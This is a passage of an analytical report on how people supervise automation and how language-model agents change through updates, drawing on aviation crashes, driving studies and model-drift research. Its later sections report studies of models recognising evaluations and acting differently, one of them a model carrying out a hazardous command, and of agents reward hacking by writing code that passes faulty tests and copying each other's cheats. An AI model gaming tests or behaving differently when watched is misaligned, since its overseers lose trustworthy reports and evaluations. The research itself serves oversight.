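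They also objected to measuring awareness by having crews rate, after each scenario, how important various plant parameters had been. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and ratings given at the end can't show what the operator knew when the fault began. The operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, which fits the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. The research on measurement found that self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, but experienced operators may still recognise when an arrangement would leave them less able to handle an emergency.

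The sample was also small, with eight crews each working under all four conditions. By this report's own calculation, a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could easily have missed any effect on failure performance that wasn't large. The rise in awareness was statistically significant, so the small sample can't account for it, and any doubts about it have to rest on the measure of awareness.

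In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) used three aviation events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can do exactly what its designers intended and still mislead people, for example when a sensor feeds it false data.

The developer's case shows why the definition matters. After the weekend update, her agent ran only nearby tests because its instructions told it to, so it had not broken down. But the fault was in how the agent worked, which also makes the case different from a stuck valve in a plant that a reliable assistant helps to monitor. Neither the control-room experiment nor a typical laboratory breakdown reproduces that situation. There is also little evidence either way on whether the lumberjack effect holds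 for experts. Two of the realistic studies that found no effect on awareness were even smaller than the nuclear one, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other.

### Practising failure, staying active and seeing more

Wickens recommends letting people experience an automation failure during training, before they encounter one at work. He cites experiments by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues on this kind of training, and argues that what people learn from experience lasts longer than what they learn from description. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so their participants had at most been told that the automation could fail. The results may therefore overstate the drawbacks of automation for trained supervisors.

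A trainer could plant a faulty edit among an agent's real ones and see whether the developer catches it. Repeating this at irregular intervals would restore some of the visible variation that helped people in the 1993 experiment. Like other training, the exercise can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has found yet, but the developer may learn to open the log more often.

Another remedy is to leave the person a real part of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation in a simulated combat flight. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also made fewer tracking errors with either level of automation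 than under manual control, so automation still helped when the pilot kept the final decision.

An approval prompt also gives the developer the final decision, but the agent has already chosen the command. She can accept or refuse it without working out what she would have done, which leaves her near the passive end of the distinction that Endsley and Kiris drew. To keep her active in the sense that seemed to matter in their experiment, the agent would have to leave some choices to her, for example by asking her which tests should count before it starts.

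People can also take the whole task back from time to time. According to the National Academies, alternating automated and manual periods improved joint performance, skill retention and engagement during the manual periods. They see an advantage in letting the person decide when to switch, since she can then prepare for it, although she may be too busy to do so. They are less optimistic about sharing control within a task, because intermediate degrees of automation gave better awareness than full automation but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

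The third remedy is transparency, which here means showing people what the automation is doing and why. The automation can display its current targets, explain a recommendation, show how confident it is, or give easy access to the raw data. Wickens reports a review of 15 experiments, of which 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures and none found that it increased the harm. He calls transparency one of the great successes of the field and asks whether it might be "a free lunch".

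Wickens's count is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how large the reductions were, and transparency did not help in three experiments. He also advises keeping displays simple so that they don't add to the user's workload. A more basic limit, according to the National Academies, is that greater transparency helps only once the person is attending to the system. A complete test log, for example, doesn't help a developer who sees no reason to open it.

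Some transparency experiments come unusually close to the problem of a changing agent. Participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles using automated advice. The advice was sometimes wrong because the commander's intentions, a vehicle's fuel or the weather had changed, even though the automation and its sensors worked as designed. To reject such advice, a participant had to compare the assumptions behind it with the present situation. A supervisor can do the same for a coding agent if its plan lists its assumptions, such as which database the shop uses. When the agent itself changes, she also needs to know how it used to behave, which a display of its current plan doesn't show.

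### From fixed automation to agents that change

The findings about people are the most likely to carry over to language-model agents. A developer has limited attention, other work competes for it, and she learns less from reading a solution than from working one out, whether the automation is an expert system or a language model. The specific quantities transfer poorly. Complacency took 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 experiment, but that was in a simulation with gauges to watch and faults arriving throughout the session, so the figure doesn't predict how many days a developer will keep opening a test log.

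Laboratory failures also tend to be easier to recognise than an agent's. The meta-analysis measured recovery after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. An agent that has become worse at database changes still delivers them with the usual summary. The supervisor must notice the problem before she can start to recover from it, so the laboratory results may understate the total delay.

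Most experiments gave participants a fixed number of failures at random points, so participants could learn only how often the automation failed. At work, reliability depends on circumstances, and people can learn the pattern, as the developer did with time zones. An update can make that knowledge misleading. Because these experiments had no such pattern to learn, they leave the effect of outdated expertise largely untested.

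The laboratory automation also had few functions, and the experimenters could describe everything it would do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that a system's possible behaviour is bounded well enough for a sample to represent all of it. Another is that evidence stays valid as long as nobody changes the system, which need not hold for an agent with memory. The review concerns testing for military use and does not measure how well people supervise, but it identifies a problem for repeating the classic experiments with agents. Richard and colleagues note that people can match their reliance only to a defined level of performance. An experimenter who can't establish that level can't tell whether a participant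 relied on the agent too much.

Even the degree of automation is hard to rank. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that taught pilots a single scale of automation levels and later abandoned it, because pilots can switch features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle on and off separately. Coding agents are hard to rank for the same reason. One may edit files freely but ask before using the network, while another may use the network freely but only propose edits. An update that widens one permission and narrows another does not move the agent up or down a single scale, so the lumberjack effect gives no clear prediction about it.

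In some respects agents are easier to supervise than a simulated aircraft. A pilot has to keep flying while working out what has gone wrong, but a developer can usually stop the agent, read a record of its steps, restore an earlier version of the code, and run the old and new versions of the agent on the same job. Taking a few extra seconds or minutes to decide mattered in the takeover experiments but would rarely matter to her. The main risk is that she suspects nothing for days, while faulty edits reach customers and later work builds on them.

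## Accidents, field studies and rules in aviation and driving

Airline pilots train for years on the automation they supervise, and after a crash, investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes from the flight recorders. Drivers of partly automated cars have much less training, and their cars may get new software overnight. Experience in both fields shows how an outdated or incomplete mental model of the automation causes harm outside the laboratory, and how regulators have responded.

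### Losing track of the mode

A mode error is acting as if a system were in one operating state, or mode, when it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that it requires both a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes and a person who has lost track of the current mode. Researchers first studied such errors in word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until the user acted. An airliner's flight management system can fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. It can also change mode without any input, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, so a pilot can get into trouble by not acting.

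One of their examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. It involved a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. In that mode it also disregards any altitude limits the crew programmed earlier. There were at least three ways to activate open descent, and the accident involved an indirect one:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had entered earlier, which put the automation into its altitude acquisition mode.
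2. The pilot, apparently unaware of this, selected a lower altitude.
3. In altitude acquisition mode, that selection activated open descent, and the engines went to idle.
4. Without power, the automation could hold the selected speed only by descending very fast.
5. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

A cockpit display showed the active mode. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot missed the transition because he expected no change and so may not have watched the display closely.

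Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip designed to test their knowledge of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% of them did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was just trying to follow the standard procedure. When air traffic control later told the pilots to break off an automatic approach, most knew only one way to disengage the approach mode, and 14 believed that at least one inappropriate method would work.

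These figures show that qualified pilots can fly with large gaps in their mental models, and that these gaps show up only when something unusual happens. The figures don't measure how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights, because the trip was full of events chosen to expose gaps.

Sarter and Woods blame faulty mental models and displays that are hard to interpret. In one aircraft, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display, and a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. The most direct remedy is fewer and simpler modes, but manufacturers are under pressure to offer many because their customers want different things.

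Coding agents have modes too. Many can either propose edits or apply them, and some switch from proposing to applying when the user approves a plan. Suppose a developer approves a plan one evening and types a half-formed idea the next morning, expecting a proposal. The agent is still in its editing mode, so it changes the code. She could learn to avoid this mistake if the rule for switching stayed the same, but an update can change the rule, as the rules changed for pilots who moved to the Boeing 737 MAX.

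### A new function in a familiar aircraft

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than the previous 737. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to an existing trim system.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps fully retracted. When the reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued,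 MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. If a sensor was stuck at a high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the flight crew manuals and training contained no information about MCAS.

The aircraft also lacked an alert that pilots of earlier 737s would have expected. Boeing had designed every 737 MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air, the Indonesian airline in the first crash, had not chosen. When Boeing discovered the error, it concluded that the error did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for the next display software update. A pilot who knew the older aircraft could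 easily have assumed that the sensors agreed because no message appeared. An agent's user could make the same mistake if an update removed a warning she had come to rely on.

### What the Lion Air crew faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns that an aircraft is about to stall. Messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude on radar, and later for its speed.

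After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating because it works only with the flaps retracted. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A pilot who knew that MCAS depended on the flaps would have had a strong clue to the cause, and perhaps a way to stop the nose-down movements.

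The two pilots did not share what they knew. KNKT found that the captain had been holding the aircraft's altitude with repeated nose-up trim, but he handed over control without telling the first officer how much trim it needed. The first officer, who had been busy finding and reading a checklist, pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds (about 46 kg) but trimmed too little, and the aircraft kept descending. In Endsley's terms, this was partly a failure of teamwork awareness between the two pilots.

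Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which they turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Boeing's test pilots tried this in a simulator, but it only moved the stabiliser and didn't reproduce the shaking column or the disagreement messages that a faulty sensor would also cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. A test of agent supervisors could have the same weakness if it gives them one clear fault and nothing else to think about.

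### Causes other than awareness

The aircraft's design contributed to the crash along with a failure of awareness. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a design that compared both sensors might have prevented the crash however little the pilots knew. World of Aviation reproduces the Indonesian investigators' list of contributing factors, which includes this choice and the mistaken assumptions about crews that made it seem acceptable. The certification process allowed those assumptions, and the NTSB noted that they were consistent with the regulator's guidance.

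Maintenance also contributed. An engineer had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one was out of alignment by about 21 degrees. The installation test should have revealed this, but the engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft. According to his training records, the first officer had previously had difficulty handling the aircraft. The crew reported a flight control problem but did not declare an emergency, and air traffic control then gave them eight heading changes, which added to their workload.

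Two other flights help show how much knowledge mattered. The evening before the crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, although their manuals did not mention MCAS either. Before departure, an engineer had told them about the aircraft's recent problems and the new sensor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit also warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed the automatic trimming and turned it off with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

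In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Four months earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered an expanded runaway stabiliser procedure for the 737 MAX. The procedure described the effects of a faulty sensor and required pilots to leave the stabiliser trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose was already trimmed too far down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim briefly worked again, which suggests somebody had turned the switches back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

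One crew recovered without knowing about MCAS, and another crashed after the regulator had published the right procedure. Three flights are too few to measure the effect of knowledge, and they differed in other ways. For example, the Ethiopian sensor readings were 59 degrees apart instead of about 20. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, while the NTSB (2023) objected that their report paid too little attention to human performance.

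The Ethiopian crash shows why a notice of a change may not be enough. A notice starts with the cause and lists its effects, but a supervisor in trouble sees those effects first, mixed with the effects of other causes, and has to work out the cause in time to use the remedy. If a release note lists twenty changes, the developer may not connect a strange refund with the line about faster tests.

### Recoveries that leave no trace

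The captain who landed safely in Jakarta reported the disagreement messages and a warning light. He didn't mention the automatic trimming, the cutout switches or the manual flying. He also left out the shaking column, which he thought was a result of the airspeed problem. According to KNKT, he omitted these details because he didn't fully understand how the symptoms were connected. The company's duty manager treated the event as a routine problem, and the engineer in Jakarta worked on the airspeed and altitude faults. The next crew took off with the same faulty sensor.

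If that next flight had not crashed, few people would have known how close the earlier one came to crashing. Accident reports can show in detail how oversight fails and how severe the result can be, but not how often it succeeds, because they include few of the successes. Suppose investigators find ten crashes that began with a mode error. Oversight failed half the time if crews made 20 such errors in that period, but only once in 2,000 errors if they made 20,000, and the reports alone can't show which rate is right.

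Boeing's records show that between 2001 and 2018, crews reported 27 cases in which a 737's stall warning went off during or shortly after take-off. They turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, including the Lion Air flight the evening before the crash. The outcome of the other case is unknown. These reports are more informative than the crashes alone, but they cover only what crews choose to report. Incident reports about language models are also limited to what people choose to report.

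### Drivers and overnight updates

Field studies of ordinary use can fill part of this gap. For *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her situation awareness and her problems with its automated features. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, inadequate training, difficulty forming a mental model and susceptibility to distraction. Her awareness also became more variable. She had to make a series of separate decisions about what the car should do instead of steering continuously, and some of these decisions were more complex than those in ordinary driving.

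The study's only participant was its author, so it can't show how common these problems are. But some of the results are more striking because she was an expert on how people lose track of automation and still experienced mode confusion in a car that anyone with a licence could buy and drive.

Updates to advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as adaptive cruise control, add to the difficulty, because drivers may have to revise a mental model they have only just formed. In *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied updates that cars receive remotely, and compared how well people understood a new system with how confident they were in their understanding. People who had experienced a collision warning and intervention system were more confident but understood it no better, while those who had experienced a driving control system understood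 it better but were not necessarily more confident.

This is probably because a driving control system acts throughout a trip, so drivers keep seeing how it behaves. A collision system rarely acts, and a driver may take its inactivity as a sign that she understands it. If the same is true of agents, a developer who spends a few days on routine work after an update would learn how the agent usually behaves but little about what it does when a deployment fails, and she might become overconfident.

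Kim also found that people understood a new system better where it shared features with the old one, and had difficulty where the two were inconsistent. This is evidence about outdated expertise, which most of the laboratory experiments didn't test. However, Kim measured understanding and confidence, not how people drove afterwards, so the work doesn't show whether the confusion led to more dangerous driving.

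How drivers find out about a change is less clear. In a survey by Murat Dikmen, most Tesla drivers checked several sources of information, but not the owner's manual, when their car's software received an update. *Exploring the learning strategies of drivers* (2025) reports interviews with 23 US drivers experienced with partial automation, who learned about it mainly by trial and error. Both findings could be true, since a driver can read about an update and still learn mainly by driving. The Tesla drivers were also describing their own habits, and they may have remembered the updates they looked up better than the ones they ignored.

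Trial and error is a poor way to discover a rare fault, and it is less reliable when the system behaves inconsistently. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* found that performance varied both between cars and within the same car, with some of the worst results in seemingly simple situations such as detecting a lane departure. It also warns that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden safety problems. Keith Barry of Consumer Reports describes two cases from 2025. The driver of a Volvo XC90 crashed after an update affected the brakes, and some Jeeps lost power on the road after a failed update. Both manufacturers corrected the faults with further updates. Those drivers could hardly have learned of the problems from experience, because the first sign was the failure itself.

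### Who has to learn about a change

A pilot who is qualified on one version of an aircraft must complete differences training before flying another if the regulator finds that the differences matter. The FAA grades this training from level A, which pilots can complete by reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The system relies on somebody comparing the two versions and working out which differences a pilot needs to know about.

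That comparison failed with the 737 MAX. The FAA set the training for pilots of the previous 737 at level B, which they could complete on a computer, and the material did not cover MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS (a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud). Simulator time is expensive for airlines, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to present a new version as almost identical to the old one. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required simulator training for its pilots.

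Agents are updated too often for supervisors to take a training course on each new version. Nearly twenty years separated the 737 MAX from the version before it, and an airline can afford a course at that interval but not every month. A lighter form of training might still be practical for agents with dangerous permissions. The vendor or employer would run the old and new versions on the same jobs and show the supervisor a handful where the results differ before she starts work with the new one.

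Cars change more often, and the rules for them focus on the manufacturer. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. They must keep track of which software each vehicle has, assess whether an update affects safety or the features that authorities approved, and go back to the authorities if it affects those features. For over-the-air updates, they must make it possible to inform the user before the update about its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions, and afterwards about whether it succeeded. The EU and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

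Regulation 156 would have given the developer notice, before the update, that it would change how the agent works. But it doesn't require anyone to check that the user has read or understood the notice, which is what an examination or a simulator session is for. Kim's results suggest that the lack of a check matters most when an update contradicts what drivers already know.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

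This duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the original date for high-risk systems as 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it in July 2026. The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain that technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing compliance were late.

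Article 14 does not mention updates. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, and an update changes how it treats career gaps. One could argue that the article covers this, because oversight has to be effective throughout the period of use, and a recruiter who knows only the old behaviour no longer understands the system's limitations. But the provider has to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, and the article does not oblige anyone to tell the recruiter about the change. Other parts of the Act require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but a small change to an agent's instructions might not qualify as one. A coding agent like the developer's would normally fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 would not require its vendor to tell her about the tests.

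## How language-model agents change, from tests and incident reports

Nobody has a list of the differences between a new version of a language model and the old one, because the weights don't reveal how a model will behave. Boeing's engineers could have written such a list for the 737 MAX, but testers of language models have to give both versions the same tasks, and they find only the differences that those tasks bring out. Companies' incident reports can also show how long a harmful change lasted in everyday use before somebody corrected it, which these tests can't.

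### What an update breaks

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026). The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Those models are long out of date, but the second result still shows how a change that a reader would hardly notice can break software that depends on a model's exact output.

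More recent studies keep the instructions fixed and change only the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. A grade counted as a regression when the older version matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not. With a simple prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, and 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

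Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the grades the older model got right, but their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all grades. Accuracy fell by 21 points, from about 58% to about 37%, but losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by only about 16 points. If the 28.0% is a share of all grades, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that its predecessor got right.

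The same update slightly raised accuracy with a second prompt, which made the model work through a list of questions before grading. An update could therefore harm one team's results and help another's, even if both use the same model for the same purpose. A colleague's good experience with a new version is weak evidence of how that version will handle a developer's own instructions.

Overall scores can hide how much a model changes between versions. Cacioli asked old and new versions of two open models, both small enough to run on a home computer, 2,000 exam questions, repeating each question ten times to separate real changes from chance. Meta's Llama gained 1.6 percentage points overall between versions 3 and 3.1, but it became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Alibaba's Qwen gained 2.8 points between versions 2.5 and 3, becoming reliably better on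 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, so one model's losses did not predict the other's. Larger models answer more questions correctly every time, and may change less between versions.

Asking each question several times made the comparison more reliable. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions, a quarter of the apparent changes were noise, and the comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes. A developer who reruns each old job only once after an update could easily be misled in the same way. Cacioli's figures suggest that three runs of each would be enough for a fairly reliable comparison, at least for questions of this kind.

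Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models and looked for a sign in the new model's output of which answers had gone wrong. They found none that worked across tasks and updates. On one set of exam questions, the best sign was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Among questions the old version had answered correctly, confidence was lower for a newly wrong answer than for a still-correct one 82% to 85% of the time. A supervisor without an answer key would not know which questions the old version had answered correctly, and without that knowledge the figure was 59% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

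Users can guard against changes in a model by building a set of tests from their own work. The makers of Tursio, a search tool for company data, had prompts that passed every test with GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that 98% of the tests passed with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview, and the company could see exactly which ones failed. *Test Before You Deploy* argues that companies should test every model update before accepting it, as they would an update to any other software they depend on.

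### Changes behind an unchanged name

Users can test an update before accepting it only if they control when it arrives. Many providers offer fixed versions of their models for this purpose. In a practice called pinning, the user's software specifies the name of one particular version instead of a general name that the provider can point at newer versions.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) audited what nine companies publish about the models they sell access to. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that users could pin, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek's general name for its chat model covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight companies kept public change notes, which covered launches and prices more reliably than behaviour. Fewer than half documented changes in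 the behaviour of existing versions, and only two marked the changes that mattered for safety. None of the seven companies that also ran a public chatbot disclosed which exact version the chatbot used.

One person scored the audit, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The audit measures what companies disclose, so a company with poor change notes may still rarely change its models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers for changes. They sent each service the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it returned for the most likely first pieces of its reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside a service's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86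 per service per year, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

All but three of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company hosting such a model can still alter how it runs, though customers might expect it to stay the same. The method can't distinguish a new model from the same model running on new hardware or software, and some of the changes may have made no practical difference. But the threshold for flagging a change was high, so the researchers probably missed smaller ones.

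A model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

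Pinning a model version has limits even where a provider offers it. Providers eventually retire old versions, and users who pin one miss later improvements. The harness around the model can also still change, because pinning holds only the model constant.

### Drift within a long conversation

An agent can also get worse during one session while its model and harness stay the same. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) built 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with one exact answer. Three models each went through 30 such conversations under two conditions. In one, the model saw the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In the other, it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

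With the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop. In conversations where every question was easy, accuracy from turn 21 onwards was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

Şenol then checked whether anything other than the wrong answers would have given the decline away. For one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, it was possible to follow three signs of quality over the whole conversation:

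| Sign of quality | First five turns | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Lack of contradiction between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similar wording in repeated attempts | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Agreement between repeated attempts fell slowly, and long after most of the accuracy had been lost. Their wording became more alike as the answers got worse. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and reach the same wrong total each time. Şenol also applied standard statistical detectors, including CUSUM, but none gave a dependable early warning across the models, partly because the decline began at once and left no healthy period for comparison.

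A single conversation also contains too little evidence to reveal smaller drops in accuracy. In simulations with accuracy starting at 80%, a detector watching one conversation was reliable only for drops of about 50 points. It could detect drops of 20 points when it pooled six conversations, and drops of 10 points when it pooled eighteen. This strengthens the earlier case for supervisors to pool their findings.

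The size of the collapse probably does not carry over to current coding agents. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind the best available, and a newer open model was left out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The tested models also had no files or tools. A coding agent can reread the code, which works rather like the correct summary. The finding applies more to information recorded only in the conversation, such as the developer's morning request to leave the refund code alone.

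Claims about drift also need careful controls. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, first found that a long context shifted the behaviour of an agent he had built, but that context was the same text repeated. When he used varied text instead, he found no measurable shift up to 150,000 tokens (pieces of text). The study was small, and he was testing only his own agent, but it shows how easily a test of long contexts can measure the effect of something other than length, such as repetition.

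### Tests that a model recognises

All these tests rely on a model acting the same way when nobody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model which recognises a test may behave better than usual because somebody is watching, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, and they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) quotes figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But the rate at which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A supervisor reading the model's output would have concluded that it suspected tests less often.

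*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. The difference it detected might be as superficial as the layout of the prompts, and the result doesn't show that the models act on it. Still, one independent evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

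The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), models gave commands to simulated robots in hazardous situations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models differed in the same direction, but the paper reports no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the scene was a simulation and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, then carried out the hazardous instruction. The gap could also arise because an obviously dangerous scene makes a model both more suspicious and more careful.

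Developers can check how realistic their tests are by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during them and in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model's rates were similar in safety tests and ordinary use, except in one set of tests. The report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates are only partly reassuring. For the developer of the online shop, old jobs from her own code base are probably the best test material she has, because they look exactly like her ordinary work.

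### An agent among cheating neighbours

An agent's context also includes other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy each other's cheating. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault. It cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

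When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of each other's submissions. When that record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one that always cheated. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison was not controlled, because exposure grew over the rounds along with the cheating. But Vaid varied the record directly in the team experiments, and those results suggest that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

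The effect also depended heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. On the second problem given to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Teams of agents therefore don't always cheat, but a supervisor who has watched one agent work honestly alone can't assume that a team of them will be honest too.

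Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. A developer who refuses one agent's dishonest edit should probably also remove it from any notes that her other agents read. She may have trouble spotting the edit, because the agent's report that all tests pass will be true.

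### Claude Code in spring 2026

Incident reports show what such changes look like to people at work. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In March and April 2026, many of its users complained that it had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes, all of them in the harness:

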